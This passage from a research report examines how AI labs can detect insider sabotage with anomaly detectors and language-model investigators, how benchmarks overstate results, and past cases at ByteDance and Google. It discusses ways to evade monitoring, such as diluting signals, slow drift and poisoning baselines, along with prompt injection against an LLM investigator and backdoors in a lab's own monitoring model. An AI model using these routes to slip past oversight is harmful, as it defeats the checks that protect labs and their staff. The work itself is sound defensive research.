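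Adding more ordinary features dilutes a strong signal further. With the same p-value of 0.01 and nine others at 0.5, Fisher's method gives a pooled p-value of about 0.36, and over a thousand people look at least as unusual. A detector could instead use only each person's most unusual feature. With ten independent features, about 9.6% of normal days have at least one at 0.01 or below, so 287 people would look at least as unusual. This rule works better than pooling when all the evidence is in one feature, but worse when it is spread across several. For example, Fisher's method pools three features at 0.05 each to about 0.006, a much stronger signal than any one of them. The better choice depends on whether sabotage leaves one strong trace or several weak ones, which a lab can't know in advance. Real features, such as files read and bytes read, also overlap, so treating them as independent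 counts the same evidence twice.

Dilution affects the other methods too. An isolation forest that chooses among 35 features has only a 25% chance of using a particular feature in ten splits, so most trees never use the feature that would reveal the anomaly. In a sequence model, if a day has 100 events, each with a probability of one half, replacing one with a one-in-a-thousand event raises the average score only from 0.69 to 0.76.

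Angdembay measured the effect by comparing each simulated insider's days of misconduct with that person's own normal days. When the score counted only behaviour, a day of misconduct scored higher than a normal day about 85% of the time. The figure fell to 68% when the score also counted how well the model predicted the profile fields, which contain nothing about what the person did that day. Both scores used the same predictions and differed only in how they averaged them. A lab should therefore include a feature only if it has some connection to sabotage, however easy it is to collect.

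Google's designers wanted a combined score that no amount of harmless activity could lower. Their system groups a person's events into clusters of similar behaviour and adds up the highest score from each cluster. A hundred near-identical events therefore count roughly once, while different kinds of odd behaviour each add to the total. The designers admit that clustering doesn't fully guarantee that harmless activity can't lower the score, but it avoids the worst of the dilution that averaging would cause.

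### Thresholds and ranked lists

A score becomes an alert when it passes a threshold or ranks high enough among other scores. Yumlembam and colleagues choose a threshold that keeps the false-positive rate within a target, which is 5% on one of their datasets. They score each action separately, so at that rate someone who performed 200 innocent actions in a day could expect to trigger about ten false alerts.

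Kantchelian and colleagues evaluate a daily ranking of people. They envisage investigators taking the top ten each day, skipping anyone investigated in the previous week. This keeps the workload constant, but investigators get ten names even on days when nobody has done anything wrong.

*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* proposes setting each user's threshold according to a "trust score". If higher trust means a higher threshold, an AI lab using this method could give the least scrutiny to its senior engineers and executives, who could do the most damage.

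### Drift and relearning

Research work changes from week to week. A team finishes a training run, moves to another set of machines or hands half its routine work to coding agents, and last month's baseline no longer describes it. This change in normal behaviour is called drift. A detector that never relearns will flag more and more innocent people, so most designs update the baseline continually. One method is an exponentially weighted moving average:

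new mean = α × today's value + (1 − α) × old mean

The number α, between zero and one, sets how quickly older activity loses its influence on the mean. The engineer in the earlier example has a mean of four checkpoints a day and a standard deviation of two, held fixed here for simplicity. If α is 0.1 and a new project takes her straight to 14 a day, she scores 5 on the first day and below 2 after nine days. If her count instead rises by one checkpoint every five days, it also reaches 14 after 50 days, but by then the mean has risen to about 12, so she scores only 1 and has never looked unusual. The detector adjusts to slowly increasing misconduct just as it does to a slowly growing project.

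Slower relearning makes the gradual rise easier to detect, but it also keeps scores high for longer after the sudden new project. With α at 0.01, the gradual rise scores about 4 by day 50, which might well raise an alert, but the engineer with the new project would keep scoring above 2 for about three months. No single value of α handles both cases well, because they differ only in why the numbers changed.

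One way round this is to keep two baselines. *MV-Gate* (2026) includes features that compare a person's short-term activity with their long-term activity, using only past events. The long-term baseline can reveal a gradual change that the short-term one has absorbed, although a real change of job will produce the same gap. Another option is to control what the detector learns from. *Graph Neural Network Based Adaptive Threat Detection* periodically retrains its detector on cases confirmed as harmless or malicious, and gives more weight to recently confirmed anomalies. This should keep unexamined misconduct out of the new baseline, but it depends on investigators judging enough cases correctly, and they are most likely to misjudge subtle sabotage.

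Google's approach reduces the need to retrain the model. The model learns in training which kinds of people generally use which kinds of resources, and it receives up-to-date information about each person's peers every day. In a test with simulated attackers, a model whose training data ended a year earlier did about as well as a recent one at the very low false-positive rates that Google needs. This is encouraging for AI labs because Google also reorganises often, though its mix of work may change less in a year than a frontier lab's.

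Kantchelian and colleagues also tested what happens when misconduct gets into the training data, by adding the simulated attack events to that data as if they were normal. With up to four copies of each event, investigators could still find some of the attacks by checking one event in 100,000. With 16 copies they had to check one in 10,000, and with 256 the detector did worse than picking events at random. A few past incidents in the logs therefore do little harm, but the detector can learn to treat habitual misconduct as normal. Since a lab may still be able to repair a sabotaged model months later, it has good reason to keep old baselines and occasionally rescore recent activity against a baseline from before a project began.

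## Language models that read the records and investigate alerts

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, can read what an engineer changed as well as count the changes. It might notice the fault in the forty lines of code that silently drop the end of every long document. It can also compare the code with the stated purpose of the work, which a numerical score cannot do. If the engineer's note describes a speed improvement but the code changes which text goes into training, somebody should ask why, even if the engineer edits that file every day. The language model can also write up the case in ordinary English for the person who decides what to do.

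Language models have the greatest advantage with code and job settings, where a careful reader can often see a harmful change. Poisoned training data is harder to detect, and language models have failed to recognise some of it even when given a description of the attack. Depending on the design, the model reads the records while scoring events, after an alert, or whenever someone makes an important change.

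### A language model inside the detector

*INSIGHT-LLM* (Song and Zheng, 2025) uses a language model as the last stage of a detector. The detector takes a log of logins, file operations, emails and web visits. Four small pretrained networks turn the log into lists of numbers that represent the meaning of any text, its mood, the order and timing of actions, and the links between people and resources. Further layers convert these numbers into the form that Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, uses to represent words. The model receives them with a short instruction to classify the behaviour, and labels each activity malicious or normal.

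When Song and Zheng removed text from the inputs, the false-positive rate on one dataset rose from about 5% to 36%, more than when they removed any other input. But both their datasets come from the CERT simulations, where one type of insider uploads files to wikileaks.org, and few saboteurs would leave text that revealing.

The design has two drawbacks for an AI lab. It gives a label without a reason, so an investigator learns no more from it than from a numerical score. It also needs labelled examples of misconduct to train on, and labs have very few.

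Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann (2026), in *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators*, partly avoid both problems. They merge each person's logs into one timeline and cut it into overlapping windows of ten events. A language model reads each window and fills in a form with 17 risk indicators. A second model reads the completed forms in order and decides which windows are malicious. Neither model needs training on past cases, and an investigator can read the forms. Alghamdi and colleagues added the forms because models that judged raw logs directly gave unstable answers and too many false alarms.

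Giving the first model the three most similar earlier windows from the same person's history helped weaker models, but stronger ones did about as well without them. History would probably matter more at an AI lab, because the same checkpoint write can be routine for one engineer and alarming for another.

Alghamdi and colleagues considered it impractical to run the models on all 3.4 million windows from the 99 insiders in their data. They used 9,571, about 0.3%, which they selected using their knowledge of where the misconduct was. A lab wouldn't know that, so it would need either far more computing power or another detector to choose which windows the models read.

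### Investigating an alert

The cheaper arrangement is to let a numerical detector process everything and use a language model only on its alerts. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, built an investigator of this kind and tested it on an attack on a web server. It starts with an alert that contains only the words "Suspicious behaviour" and an overview of the logs from the surrounding half hour. The language model then works in steps:

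1. It chooses up to four prepared database queries, may write one of its own, and picks keywords to search for in the plain-text logs.
2. Ordinary software checks and runs the searches. The model's own query can read data but not change it.
3. A fresh call to the model summarises the evidence and gives a confidence between 0 and 1.
4. Another call reads only the summary and returns a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, or asks for one more round of searching.

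Without searching, none of the four models identified the attack from the alert and the overview in 100 attempts each. With the full procedure, each identified it in 81 to 100 of its 100 attempts. The attack was easy to identify, though, because it involved 286 failed logins against a single user. An insider who already has access would not leave so many failed logins.

Some design choices would also work poorly for detecting sabotage. Each query returns at most five rows, which is enough to reveal a flood of failed logins but could leave out the one line that matters among thousands. Half an hour of logs is too short to reveal damage that develops over weeks. The final call receives only the summary, so it can't recover anything the summary omits.

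*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tests language models as investigators of staff records. Its simulated company produces 51 days of chat messages, work tickets, logins and code changes. A model reads these a week at a time and flags anyone who shows at least two suspicious signals. It then reads each flagged person's full timeline and chat history and writes a verdict that cites particular records.

The two-signal rule reduces false alarms, but it misses an employee whose only suspicious act is leaving a password in a code change. Flynt runs a separate scan for such cases. The gap is more serious for sabotage, because a single edit to the training code may be the only signal, and no simple scan will find it.

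*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* uses a similar gate, but with a fixed rule instead of a language model. The gate confirms an alert only when the person's score is high enough and at least two kinds of evidence, with enough combined weight, support it. In simulation, the gate and some related filters cut confirmed false alarms from about 49 per run to fewer than one, but confirmation took more than three times as long. A lab could treat a language model's suspicion as one kind of evidence, so the model could never confirm an alert by itself.

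The framework also takes account of permission. One of its inputs is an estimate of whether the person intends harm. Each approved event that offers an innocent explanation multiplies this estimate by 0.85, so three such events reduce it by 39%. This is sensible for most staff, but nobody in the experiments misused approvals.

### The same alert with and without context

Suppose that at 3:10 one morning an engineer's account overwrites the latest checkpoint of another team's training run, which it has never written to before. The engineer ranks near the top of that day's anomaly scores. An investigator who has only the score knows the name, the time and that the activity was unusual. The cause could be sabotage, a stolen account, a coding agent's mistake or a repair, and the investigator has to decide whether to wake somebody up or wait until morning without knowing which.

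A language model with access to more records could narrow this down in a minute or two. The roster shows that the engineer was on call that night. An automatic monitor opened a job ticket for a restore from step 41,000 at 2:41, after the run crashed on a damaged checkpoint. A colleague approved a short restore script in the code review system at 3:02. The model can report that the write fits the ticket, link to all three records, and recommend checking that the new file matches the saved copy from step 41,000. An ordinary program should do that check by comparing checksums, since a language model can't determine from a log whether two files are identical.

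Now suppose the records are the same, except that the approved script also changes the list of data files the run will use when it resumes training. The anomaly score stays the same, but a model that reads the script can point out that the data change isn't in the ticket. The engineer may have a good reason for the change, perhaps because one of the old files caused the crash, so the model should raise it with the investigator as a question.

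This second case also shows how context can mislead. The roster, ticket and approval are all genuine and reassuring, so a model that only checked whether they existed would close the alert.

### Reviewing every critical change

In that example, the model read the script because a detector had flagged the write. If someone on the run's own team had made the same data change at three in the afternoon, the detector probably wouldn't have flagged it. To catch that change, a lab would need a model that reads every change to its most important code, data and job settings, including those that look normal.

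The model would read the change, the surrounding code and the ticket that explains it. It would describe what the change does, compare this with the stated purpose, and look for effects on training that the purpose doesn't explain. It would then let the change through or send a question to a human reviewer. No other design discussed here is aimed at sabotage that looks like routine work.

Its weakness is that the model has to predict how a change will affect training, which expert engineers often get wrong. A model that reads one change at a time can also miss a fault that arises only from several changes combined. And many honest changes do more than their descriptions mention, so a strict model would send back many questions.

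Anthropic's "eyes on everything" goal is the closest public commitment to this design, though it doesn't specify whether AI will read each change in full. The company has tried a related check on a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards (the signals that reinforce a model's behaviour), looking for conflicts with the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that the check had found nothing its existing reviews weren't already catching, so the company stopped running it routinely. A later rerun on a sample also flagged nothing.

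That process was not a search for sabotage, and the data may well have been clean. But the reviewer would also have found nothing if it were unable to detect a problem. To tell these two cases apart, a lab has to plant known harmful changes and count how many the reviewer finds. Anthropic does not mention such a test in its account.

### What labs say about their own use

The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* describes a language model already used to search staff records. The article relays a report by The Information, which cites a person familiar with the matter. When a news story about OpenAI's internal affairs appears, the security team reportedly gives the text to a version of ChatGPT that can access internal documents, Slack messages and email. The model looks for files or channels that contain the published information and identifies who had access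 to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

Tracing a leak is easier than detecting sabotage because the investigation starts from a known text. A lab could similarly work backwards from a known fault in a model, but this method doesn't help until someone knows that something is wrong.

Anthropic also aims to be able to investigate attacks with little or no human involvement by January 1, 2027. It plans to start with customers who misuse its products for hacking, not with its staff. These accounts come from company plans and a single-source press report, none of which gives a recall or false-positive rate for detecting insiders. The published measurements come from simulations and small tests by outside researchers.

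### Invented and mistaken explanations

A language model can write a fluent but wrong explanation. Flynt found that when his instructions gave the models less structure, they made up their own names for suspicious behaviour. Some of these names differ only in wording, but an investigator can't compare cases if the categories keep changing.

More worryingly, most models suspected the victim of an account takeover even though they had the facts right. In Flynt's simulation, an insider phones a colleague called Chris and tricks him into giving access to his account. Within minutes, someone logs in to the account from an unfamiliar device. All ten models connected the call to the login, but eight still classed Chris as suspicious or a likely threat. The other two noticed that Chris was working normally on his usual device that day, and concluded that someone else had used his account.

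This is a single case in one simulated company, so the count of eight doesn't give a general error rate. The simulated logs also had unusually helpful fields that marked a network address as anomalous or noted that a phone call came before the login. With real logs, the model would have to work this out. At an AI lab, coding agents may act under employees' accounts, which would create many more chances to blame the wrong person.

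A lab can require the model to cite a log entry for every factual statement and have ordinary software check that the entry exists. This would catch invented events, but it would not have cleared Chris, because the suspicious login was in the log.

### Inconsistent verdicts

The same model can reach different conclusions from the same evidence. When Eilertsen and colleagues ran Claude 3 Haiku 100 times on one set of harmless logs, it returned "benign" 89 times, "uncertain" ten times and "malicious" once. GPT-5-mini returned "uncertain" every time, and Google's Gemma 3 split almost evenly between "benign" and "uncertain". These are small models, and Claude 3 Haiku dates from March 2024, so current models may be more consistent. But if verdicts vary at all, chance can partly determine whether an employee is investigated.

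Flynt used a setting that removes most of the randomness, so a rerun should give the same answer, but the answer can still depend on which model is used. With the same setting and instructions, one of his models flagged 39 of 48 innocent employees during a quiet period, while most of the others flagged one. Results also depend on the instructions. When Song and Zheng removed their instruction or replaced it with an irrelevant one, the false-positive rate more than doubled.

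Upgrading the language model changes the detector, even if the rest of the security software stays the same. The lab should keep a fixed set of old cases and rerun the detector on them after every change to the model or its instructions.

### Running cost

Each investigation by Eilertsen and colleagues cost less than ten cents with the commercial models. At that price, investigating 200 alerts a day would cost under $20. Reviewing every critical change would cost more, because it would take a stronger model that also read a lot of surrounding code. If a lab made 5,000 such changes a day and each review cost $5 (both invented figures), the reviews would cost about $9 million a year, which a leading AI company could afford.

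If a lab logged a billion events a month, reading every one at ten cents each would cost $100 million a month. Yet Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents already handles that volume, according to Mint, so the company must have a much cheaper way to check most of it. A company that owns the models and the data centres may routinely do what was impractical for a university team. It is probably limited more by the time of the people who have to read the results than by computing.

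### Misleading text in the records

The person under investigation may have written some of the tickets, code comments and chat messages that a language model reads. They could include instructions that the model follows as though they came from its operator, an attack called prompt injection. Eilertsen and colleagues say this risk still needs to be addressed. Their software limits which searches the model can run, so a misled model could do little direct damage, but it could still return the wrong verdict.

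Text can also mislead the model without containing a hidden instruction. If an employee gives a false but plausible reason for a harmful change, the change will look consistent with its stated purpose. Records the employee can't write to are better evidence. In the checkpoint example, the on-call roster and the automatic ticket should count for more than a comment in the engineer's own script. A lab can label each record with its author before the model reads it, though the model may not give the labels enough weight.

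### Relying on a model that insiders help to build

An AI lab will probably want to use its own model for this work, since it is cheap to run and the records never leave the company. But the staff it monitors would include the people who train it. If one of them had planted a backdoor or a secret loyalty in the model, the security team would be relying on a compromised model to detect sabotage. Testing might not reveal the problem if the trigger were a particular person or project.

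A model from another company would avoid this circularity, but the lab would have to give a competitor's system access to its most sensitive code and messages. A model with openly published weights could run on the lab's own machines and avoid that exposure, but it may be less capable. The lab could also keep an older version of its own model, from before the period under investigation, under the control of people who don't train models, but this would protect only against recent tampering.

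Running two unrelated models and comparing their verdicts would make a backdoor in one of them much less useful. It would help less with ordinary mistakes, because unrelated models can make the same one. The eight models that blamed Chris came from six developers, and agreement between any two of them would have seemed to confirm the accusation.

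## How well detectors do in tests

Most published scores for insider-threat detectors come from tests on CERT, a set of simulated office logs used to train several of the systems above. Researchers regularly report catching more than 90% of the malicious activity in these logs. An AI lab should expect a much lower detection rate because of what the logs contain and how researchers choose their test cases.

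### The CERT data

Carnegie Mellon University and the company ExactData created the logs for Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales (ADAMS), a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Bridging the Gap* (Glasser and Lindauer, 2013) describes a program that simulates every employee of an invented organisation. Each employee's friends, colleagues, interests, personality and job satisfaction influence when they arrive, whom they email and what they read. The logs cover about 500 days in 2010 and 2011. A few employees follow a script for misconduct, which the makers developed with counter-intelligence experts.

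The releases differ in size and in how many insiders they contain. By Song and Zheng's count, release 4.2 has 1,000 employees and 32.8 million events. Its 70 insiders produced 7,316 malicious events, or about one in every 4,500 events. Release 5.2 has 2,000 employees and 79.9 million events. Its 99 insiders produced 10,306 malicious events, or about one in 7,700. Release 6.2 has 4,000 employees and only five insiders.

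In *Release 4, Dataset 2 Notes*, the dataset's makers call the amount of malicious data in release 4.2 "unrealistically high", but it is still the most widely used release. In *The Cert Dataset Decade*, Jurišić and Tomičić (2026) reviewed 131 studies and found that nearly half used release 4.2, while less than a quarter used release 6.2. They conclude that this preference has inflated the field's results.

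Jurišić and Tomičić also list the five scripts in release 6.2, none of which is clearly sabotage by this report's definition. Four are about theft. One employee uploads data to Wikileaks and leaves, and another takes data on a thumb drive while looking for work with competitors. A third searches a colleague's machine and emails files home over three months. A fourth, caught up in layoffs, uploads documents to Dropbox. Only the fifth script resembles sabotage. In it, a system administrator steals a supervisor's password with a keylogger, a program that records typing, and sends an alarming message to the whole company. This is disruptive, but the administrator doesn't damage or alter any data or code.

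Release 4.2 could hardly have included file sabotage, because its file log records only copies to removable drives. An employee who overwrote a colleague's work would leave no entry in that log. Later releases also log when files are opened, written and deleted, but none of their scripts has an insider do damage by overwriting or deleting files.

The data also suit anomaly detectors unusually well. According to the release notes, each simulated employee has a normal number of file copies and thumb-drive uses per day, and departures from these numbers "can be considered significant". The makers intended logins after hours to be significant too. They therefore decided in advance that unusual behaviour would be a good sign of misconduct, which is the main thing a lab would want to find out.

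Glasser and Lindauer say their synthetic data can confirm that a detector finds the 0.1% of employees who use USB drives most, but cannot show that such people are more likely to be malicious. They had no comparable real records to work from, so they chose most of the settings by judgement. The real data that the ADAMS programme later used was much messier than theirs.

### Recent results

The table compares five recent detectors, three of which appeared in earlier sections. Of the other two, *MambaITD* (Kong, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a sequence model that also takes account of the time between actions. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (Kausar, Muallem and colleagues, 2026) tests on CERT an adapted version of its rule that an alert needs at least two kinds of evidence. Figures marked "about" are calculated from other numbers in the same paper.

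| Detector | Release | Unit scored | Data used for the test | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and Zheng | 4.2 | Single event | January to June 2011, after training on 2010 | 96.8% | 96.3% | 4.8% |
| Song and Zheng | 5.2 | Single event | Same split by date | 94.7% | 95.1% | 5.0% |
| Kong and colleagues | 4.2 | Daily session | 20% of the data, after training on 80% | 90.8% | 91.8% | 7.9% |
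| Kong and colleagues | 5.2 | Daily session | Same 80/20 split | 91.1% | 92.5% | 6.1% |
| Yumlembam and colleagues | 5.2 | Single action | Ten employees in 2011, after training on 2010 | 100% | about 4% | 5% |
| Yumlembam and colleagues | 6.2 | Single action | 30% of selected months, insiders only | 80.2% | about 1% | 15% |
| Elbasheer and Akinfaderin | 4.2 | Person | 70 insiders and 30 others | 100% | 98.6% | about 3% |
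| Elbasheer and Akinfaderin | 6.2 | Person | 5 insiders and 120 others | 100% | 41.7% | about 6% |
| Kausar and colleagues, email evidence only | 4.2 | User-day | 70 insiders and 182 others | about 11% | 22.5% | about 0.5% |
| Kausar and colleagues, all evidence | 4.2 | User-day | Same 252 people | about 20% | about 6% | about 4% |
| Kausar and colleagues, all evidence | 4.2 | Person | Same 252 people | 81.4% | 57.6% | about 23% |

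The precision column ranges from about 1% to nearly 99%, although most of the false-positive rates are between 3% and 8%. Most of the spread in precision comes from differences between the tests rather than between the detectors.

### Test sets with too many insiders

Elbasheer and Akinfaderin provide the clearest example of how precision depends on the share of insiders, because they tried one method on test groups with very different shares. Their group for release 4.2 had 70 insiders and 30 innocent employees. The detector flagged all 70 insiders and one innocent employee, for a precision of 98.6%. Their group for release 6.2 had five insiders and 120 innocent employees, and the detector flagged all five insiders and seven innocent employees. Precision fell to 41.7%, mainly because the group had so few insiders.

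Even the second group is far more favourable than the full release, which has 3,995 innocent employees. If the detector flagged the same share of them, it would flag about 233 innocent people along with the five insiders, and precision would be about 2%. The perfect recall is also uncertain, because a detector that catches only 80% of insiders would still catch all five about a third of the time.

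In other papers the imbalance is harder to see, but the published numbers reveal it. Precision, recall and the false-positive rate together determine how many malicious cases a test contained for each innocent one:

malicious / innocent = (precision × false-positive rate) / ((1 − precision) × recall)

Song and Zheng report a precision of 0.963, a recall of 0.968 and a false-positive rate of 0.048 on release 4.2. Together, these figures imply about 1.3 malicious cases for every benign one (0.963 × 0.048 / (0.037 × 0.968)), so about 56% of the cases would have to be malicious. The real share in the release is one event in 4,500. Kong and colleagues' figures for the same release imply about 49%. Neither paper describes a balanced test set, so it's unclear how the numbers came about. If Song and Zheng's detector kept its recall and false-positive rate on the whole release, it would raise about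 7,100 correct alerts and 1.6 million false ones, a precision below 0.5%.

Song and Zheng also report F1, a kind of average of precision and recall that always lies between the two. Their F1 is higher than both precision and recall on each release, so at least one of the three numbers must be wrong each time.

Yumlembam and colleagues kept many more innocent cases in their tests, which is why their precision in the table is low. They don't report precision themselves. Their headline figure is the area under the curve, the chance that a randomly chosen malicious case gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen innocent one. On release 5.2 it is 98.6%, even though about 24 in every 25 alerts would be false. A lab that compares products by this figure could easily buy one that its investigators can't use.

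Their perfect recall on release 5.2 also rests on little evidence. The test covered 33 malicious actions by members of a group of ten employees, whom the researchers drew at random from 2,000. Such a group would contain half an insider on average, so one or two people may have committed all 33 actions. For release 6.2, the researchers used only insiders' records from the months around the misconduct. This tested whether the detector could distinguish an insider's malicious activity from the same person's ordinary activity, but didn't measure how often it would flag innocent employees.

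### Learning from the answers

Song and Zheng, Kong and colleagues, and Yumlembam and colleagues all trained their detectors on labelled examples of misconduct. Because such examples are rare, Yumlembam and colleagues copied them until they were as numerous as the innocent ones, and Kong and colleagues generated artificial variations. Both are normal ways to stop a model from ignoring a rare class. But release 4.2 repeats each script many times with different employees, so a detector can learn to recognise one Wikileaks leaker from another, whereas an AI lab's next saboteur may not resemble any earlier one.

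Researchers can also use their knowledge of the planted attacks to choose a detector's features. Yumlembam and colleagues' detector checks web addresses for Wikileaks and Dropbox, and counts words such as "jobs" and "key-logging" in emails and files. These features match the scripts for the planted attacks almost exactly. Someone who knew nothing about the scripts might well have thought of Dropbox, but probably not of all the features. Jurišić and Tomičić conclude from their review that the choice of features affects results more than model complexity does. If so, a good score on CERT may mostly reflect how well the researchers knew the dataset.

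Test results also depend on how the data are split. Song and Zheng trained on data from 2010 and tested on data from 2011, which matches how a detector would be used in practice. Kong and colleagues don't say whether their 80/20 split is chronological. With a random split, the detector could be trained on what an insider did on Wednesday and tested on what the same insider did on Tuesday. It would also have been trained on later changes in everyone's habits, so the test wouldn't show how well it copes with drift.

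These choices can change the score of the same method. Several papers use DeepLog, an older sequence model, for comparison. On release 5.2, its false-positive rate is 19% in Yumlembam and colleagues' table and 9% in Kong and colleagues'. The rate for a newer method called LAN is 4% in Yumlembam and colleagues' table and almost 9% in Song and Zheng's. A claim that a new detector beats the previous best by two or three percentage points is therefore weak evidence of improvement unless the researchers ran both detectors under the same conditions.

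### A more sober result

Kausar and colleagues report much lower scores, which are probably the most useful in the table. Their evaluation is more realistic than most because it covers a long period in which misconduct is fairly rare. Of the 76,622 user-days, 966 (1.26%) are malicious. However, a program generated all of the CERT data, so Kausar and colleagues are wrong to describe it as "a real enterprise insider-threat dataset", and Song and Zheng are wrong to call it "real-world".

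The version that used only email evidence had the best precision for single days, at 22.5%, and caught about one malicious day in nine. The version that used all the evidence caught about one in five, but only about 6% of the days it flagged were malicious.

The same detector looks far better when the results are counted by person instead of by day. The full version flagged 57 of the 70 insiders, or 81%, and precision rose to 58%. Each insider misbehaved on about 14 days, which gave the detector several chances to catch them. It also flagged 42 of the 182 innocent employees, who had hundreds of days on which a false alarm could occur. The false alarms covered about 3,200 user-days. If a single alert was enough to flag a person, as in the team's simulation, those alerts must have fallen repeatedly on the same people. A lab would then repeatedly suspect a minority of staff whose work happens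 to look odd.

A simpler detector, based on rules and thresholds, found all 70 insiders but flagged 145 of the 182 innocent people and produced about 80 false alarms a day. An isolation forest, also simpler than the full framework, found 63 insiders, more than the framework did, but flagged 74 innocent people.

At the other extreme, a baseline that turned each user-day into a short text and looked for unusual ones raised only 0.42 false alarms a day, but it flagged just two of the 70 insiders. Its score for single days was zero, so it apparently flagged those two on days when they had done nothing wrong. A security team might be satisfied with such a system for years because it raises so few false alarms, so detectors should not be judged by their false alarms alone.

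Even these results make the detector look somewhat better than it is. Kausar and colleagues kept every insider in release 4.2 but only 182 of the 930 innocent employees. If the rest were equally active and triggered alerts at the same rate, the email version's precision would fall from 22.5% to about 7%, and the full version's precision for people would fall from 58% to about 21%.

The same paper measures how a detector performs when it moves to a new setting, which few papers do. In the team's own simulated company, 97% of the people the evidence rule flagged were insiders, compared with 58% on CERT. Recall hardly changed. Both settings are artificial, and a real company would differ more from either of them than they differ from each other.

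One component, an email classifier, did much worse. The team trained it on messages from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and tested it on 2,000 invented messages about running buildings and equipment. It flagged none of the 300 suspicious messages at its original threshold, and every message in the set at the very low threshold used in the simulation. Training on examples from the new setting almost completely solved the problem, with 100% recall and 95% precision on unfamiliar types of message. An AI lab could do the same for phishing, because it has plenty of examples, but not for sabotage.

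The simulated company also includes two scenarios that come closer to sabotage than anything in CERT. In one, an insider makes small changes to system settings over several days. In the other, an insider gains administrator rights and then pushes an unsafe configuration or suppresses alerts. The headline scores combine these two with three scenarios about leaks and theft, so they don't show how well the detector caught tampering.

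### Real activity with planted cases

A better test hides invented misconduct among the records of real employees. ADAMS started with synthetic data and later moved towards this kind of test. *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data* (Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues) describes writing fictional stories about insiders and inserting the resulting activity into the logs of real computer users. Around 2013, researchers in the programme tested a detector called PRODIGAL on real company records with planted cases of this kind. Google's test of its own system with simulated attackers, mentioned earlier, is a more recent example.

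Adding invented cases of misconduct to real staff records gives a believable false-positive rate, because the records include the odd habits, broken sensors and sudden changes of project that a simulation leaves out. The estimate of recall still depends on how realistic the invented cases are. The records may also contain real misconduct that nobody has noticed, and the test would count an alert about it as a false positive. Outsiders usually cannot repeat the work, since companies rarely publish their employees' records.

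Newer simulations try to make the invented employees more lifelike. Help Net Security's *Why a new AI tool could change how we test insider threat* (2025) describes Chimera, in which language-model agents play an organisation's staff, each with a role, duties and a simple personality. The article also says that detectors trained on data such as CERT often fail in live networks, but gives no figures. The project's page, *Dataset and Source Code*, presents ChimeraLog, a dataset covering a technology company, a finance corporation and a medical institution. Its 15 types of attack include system sabotage.

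The technology company is probably the nearest thing to an AI lab in any public dataset. But a language-model agent playing a saboteur may behave quite unlike a resentful engineer with ten years' experience. If the detector is also a language model, the test may also be circular, because one language model may be unusually good at predicting text and actions produced by another.

No public test appears to use activity from an AI lab, real or simulated. Published scores mostly concern office workers who suddenly start using thumb drives, visiting new websites or logging in at night. These scores give some reason to think that a detector would notice a policy analyst who opened a file of model weights for the first time, but almost no evidence about whether it would notice an engineer who made a harmful change to code she edits every day.

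A lab could get a good estimate of a detector's false-positive rate without a simulated company by running the detector over last year's logs in date order, since nearly all of that activity is presumably innocent. Recall is much harder to estimate. The lab would have to plant harmful but reversible changes, as it would to test an AI reviewer, but here trusted staff would make them during their normal work.

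## What monitoring caught and missed in known cases

Real cases can show what first makes a company suspect one of its own people and how long that takes, which simulations cannot. Few cases at AI labs are public. Of the four described here, only ByteDance's involved sabotage of model training. The others, at Google, xAI and OpenAI, concern theft or spying, and those at xAI and OpenAI remain allegations. Carnegie Mellon University has studied a larger number of saboteurs, though none at AI labs.

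### Training sabotage at ByteDance

After rumours spread on Chinese social media, ByteDance confirmed in a statement on October 19, 2024 that an intern had maliciously interfered with model training for a research project in its commercial technology team. The company said it had dismissed him in August and had informed his university and industry bodies. Online posts had claimed that the interference affected 8,000 processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called those figures seriously exaggerated and said that its commercial products and large language models were not affected.

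An internal notice that Chinese media published later in 2024 dated the interference to June and July and attributed it to resentment over how the team allocated resources. If those dates are right, the interference lasted up to two months, and ByteDance settled on a culprit within weeks of its end.

In November 2024 ByteDance sued the former intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. He had reportedly denied responsibility. No ruling seems to be public, so the finding that he did it is still ByteDance's own. The damages figure is also ByteDance's, though it is far below the rumoured losses.

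ByteDance has not explained publicly what raised its suspicion or which records it used. Its systems presumably kept some history of training jobs and code changes. The company may well have noticed colleagues' runs going wrong before it asked who was responsible, but that is a guess. A run that fails or wastes computing power gives a team a reason to investigate, whereas a model with a backdoor could have trained normally and the same team might never have looked.

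### Theft at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and developed software for its supercomputing data centres. According to the US Department of Justice, the original indictment dated his first upload of confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account to May 21, 2022, and the last of that series to May 2, 2023. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files, then raised the count to more than 1,000 in a second indictment. The case concerns copying, and nobody has accused Ding of damaging anything.

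According to the US Department of Justice's original indictment, Google had a system that monitored and logged certain data transfers, and it logged employee activity, including file transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. Google also recorded the times and places of badge entries, the network addresses of logins, and two-factor authentications. Even so, more than 18 months passed between the first alleged upload and the first known questions to Ding. Spread evenly over the period of the uploads, 1,000 files would be about three a day, too few to stand out in a daily count.

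Google had also been running Facade, the detector that compares people with the resources they open, since 2018. Whether Facade scored Ding's activity is not public. But it would have been unlikely to flag him for opening the files if they concerned the systems he worked on. The suspicious part was where the copies went, and a fixed rule about transfers to personal accounts is better suited to detecting that than a comparison with his peers. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that prosecutors also alleged he tried to hide his activities from Google, so the transfers may not have been obvious in the logs either.

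In December 2023, a company investigator asked Ding about files he had copied, according to Jones's account of the indictment. Ding replied that he wanted to keep evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. Records of file transfers probably prompted the questions. TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* reports that on December 8 he signed a statement saying he had deleted all his copies of sensitive data. But the Justice Department says he downloaded the stolen material to his own computer later that month.

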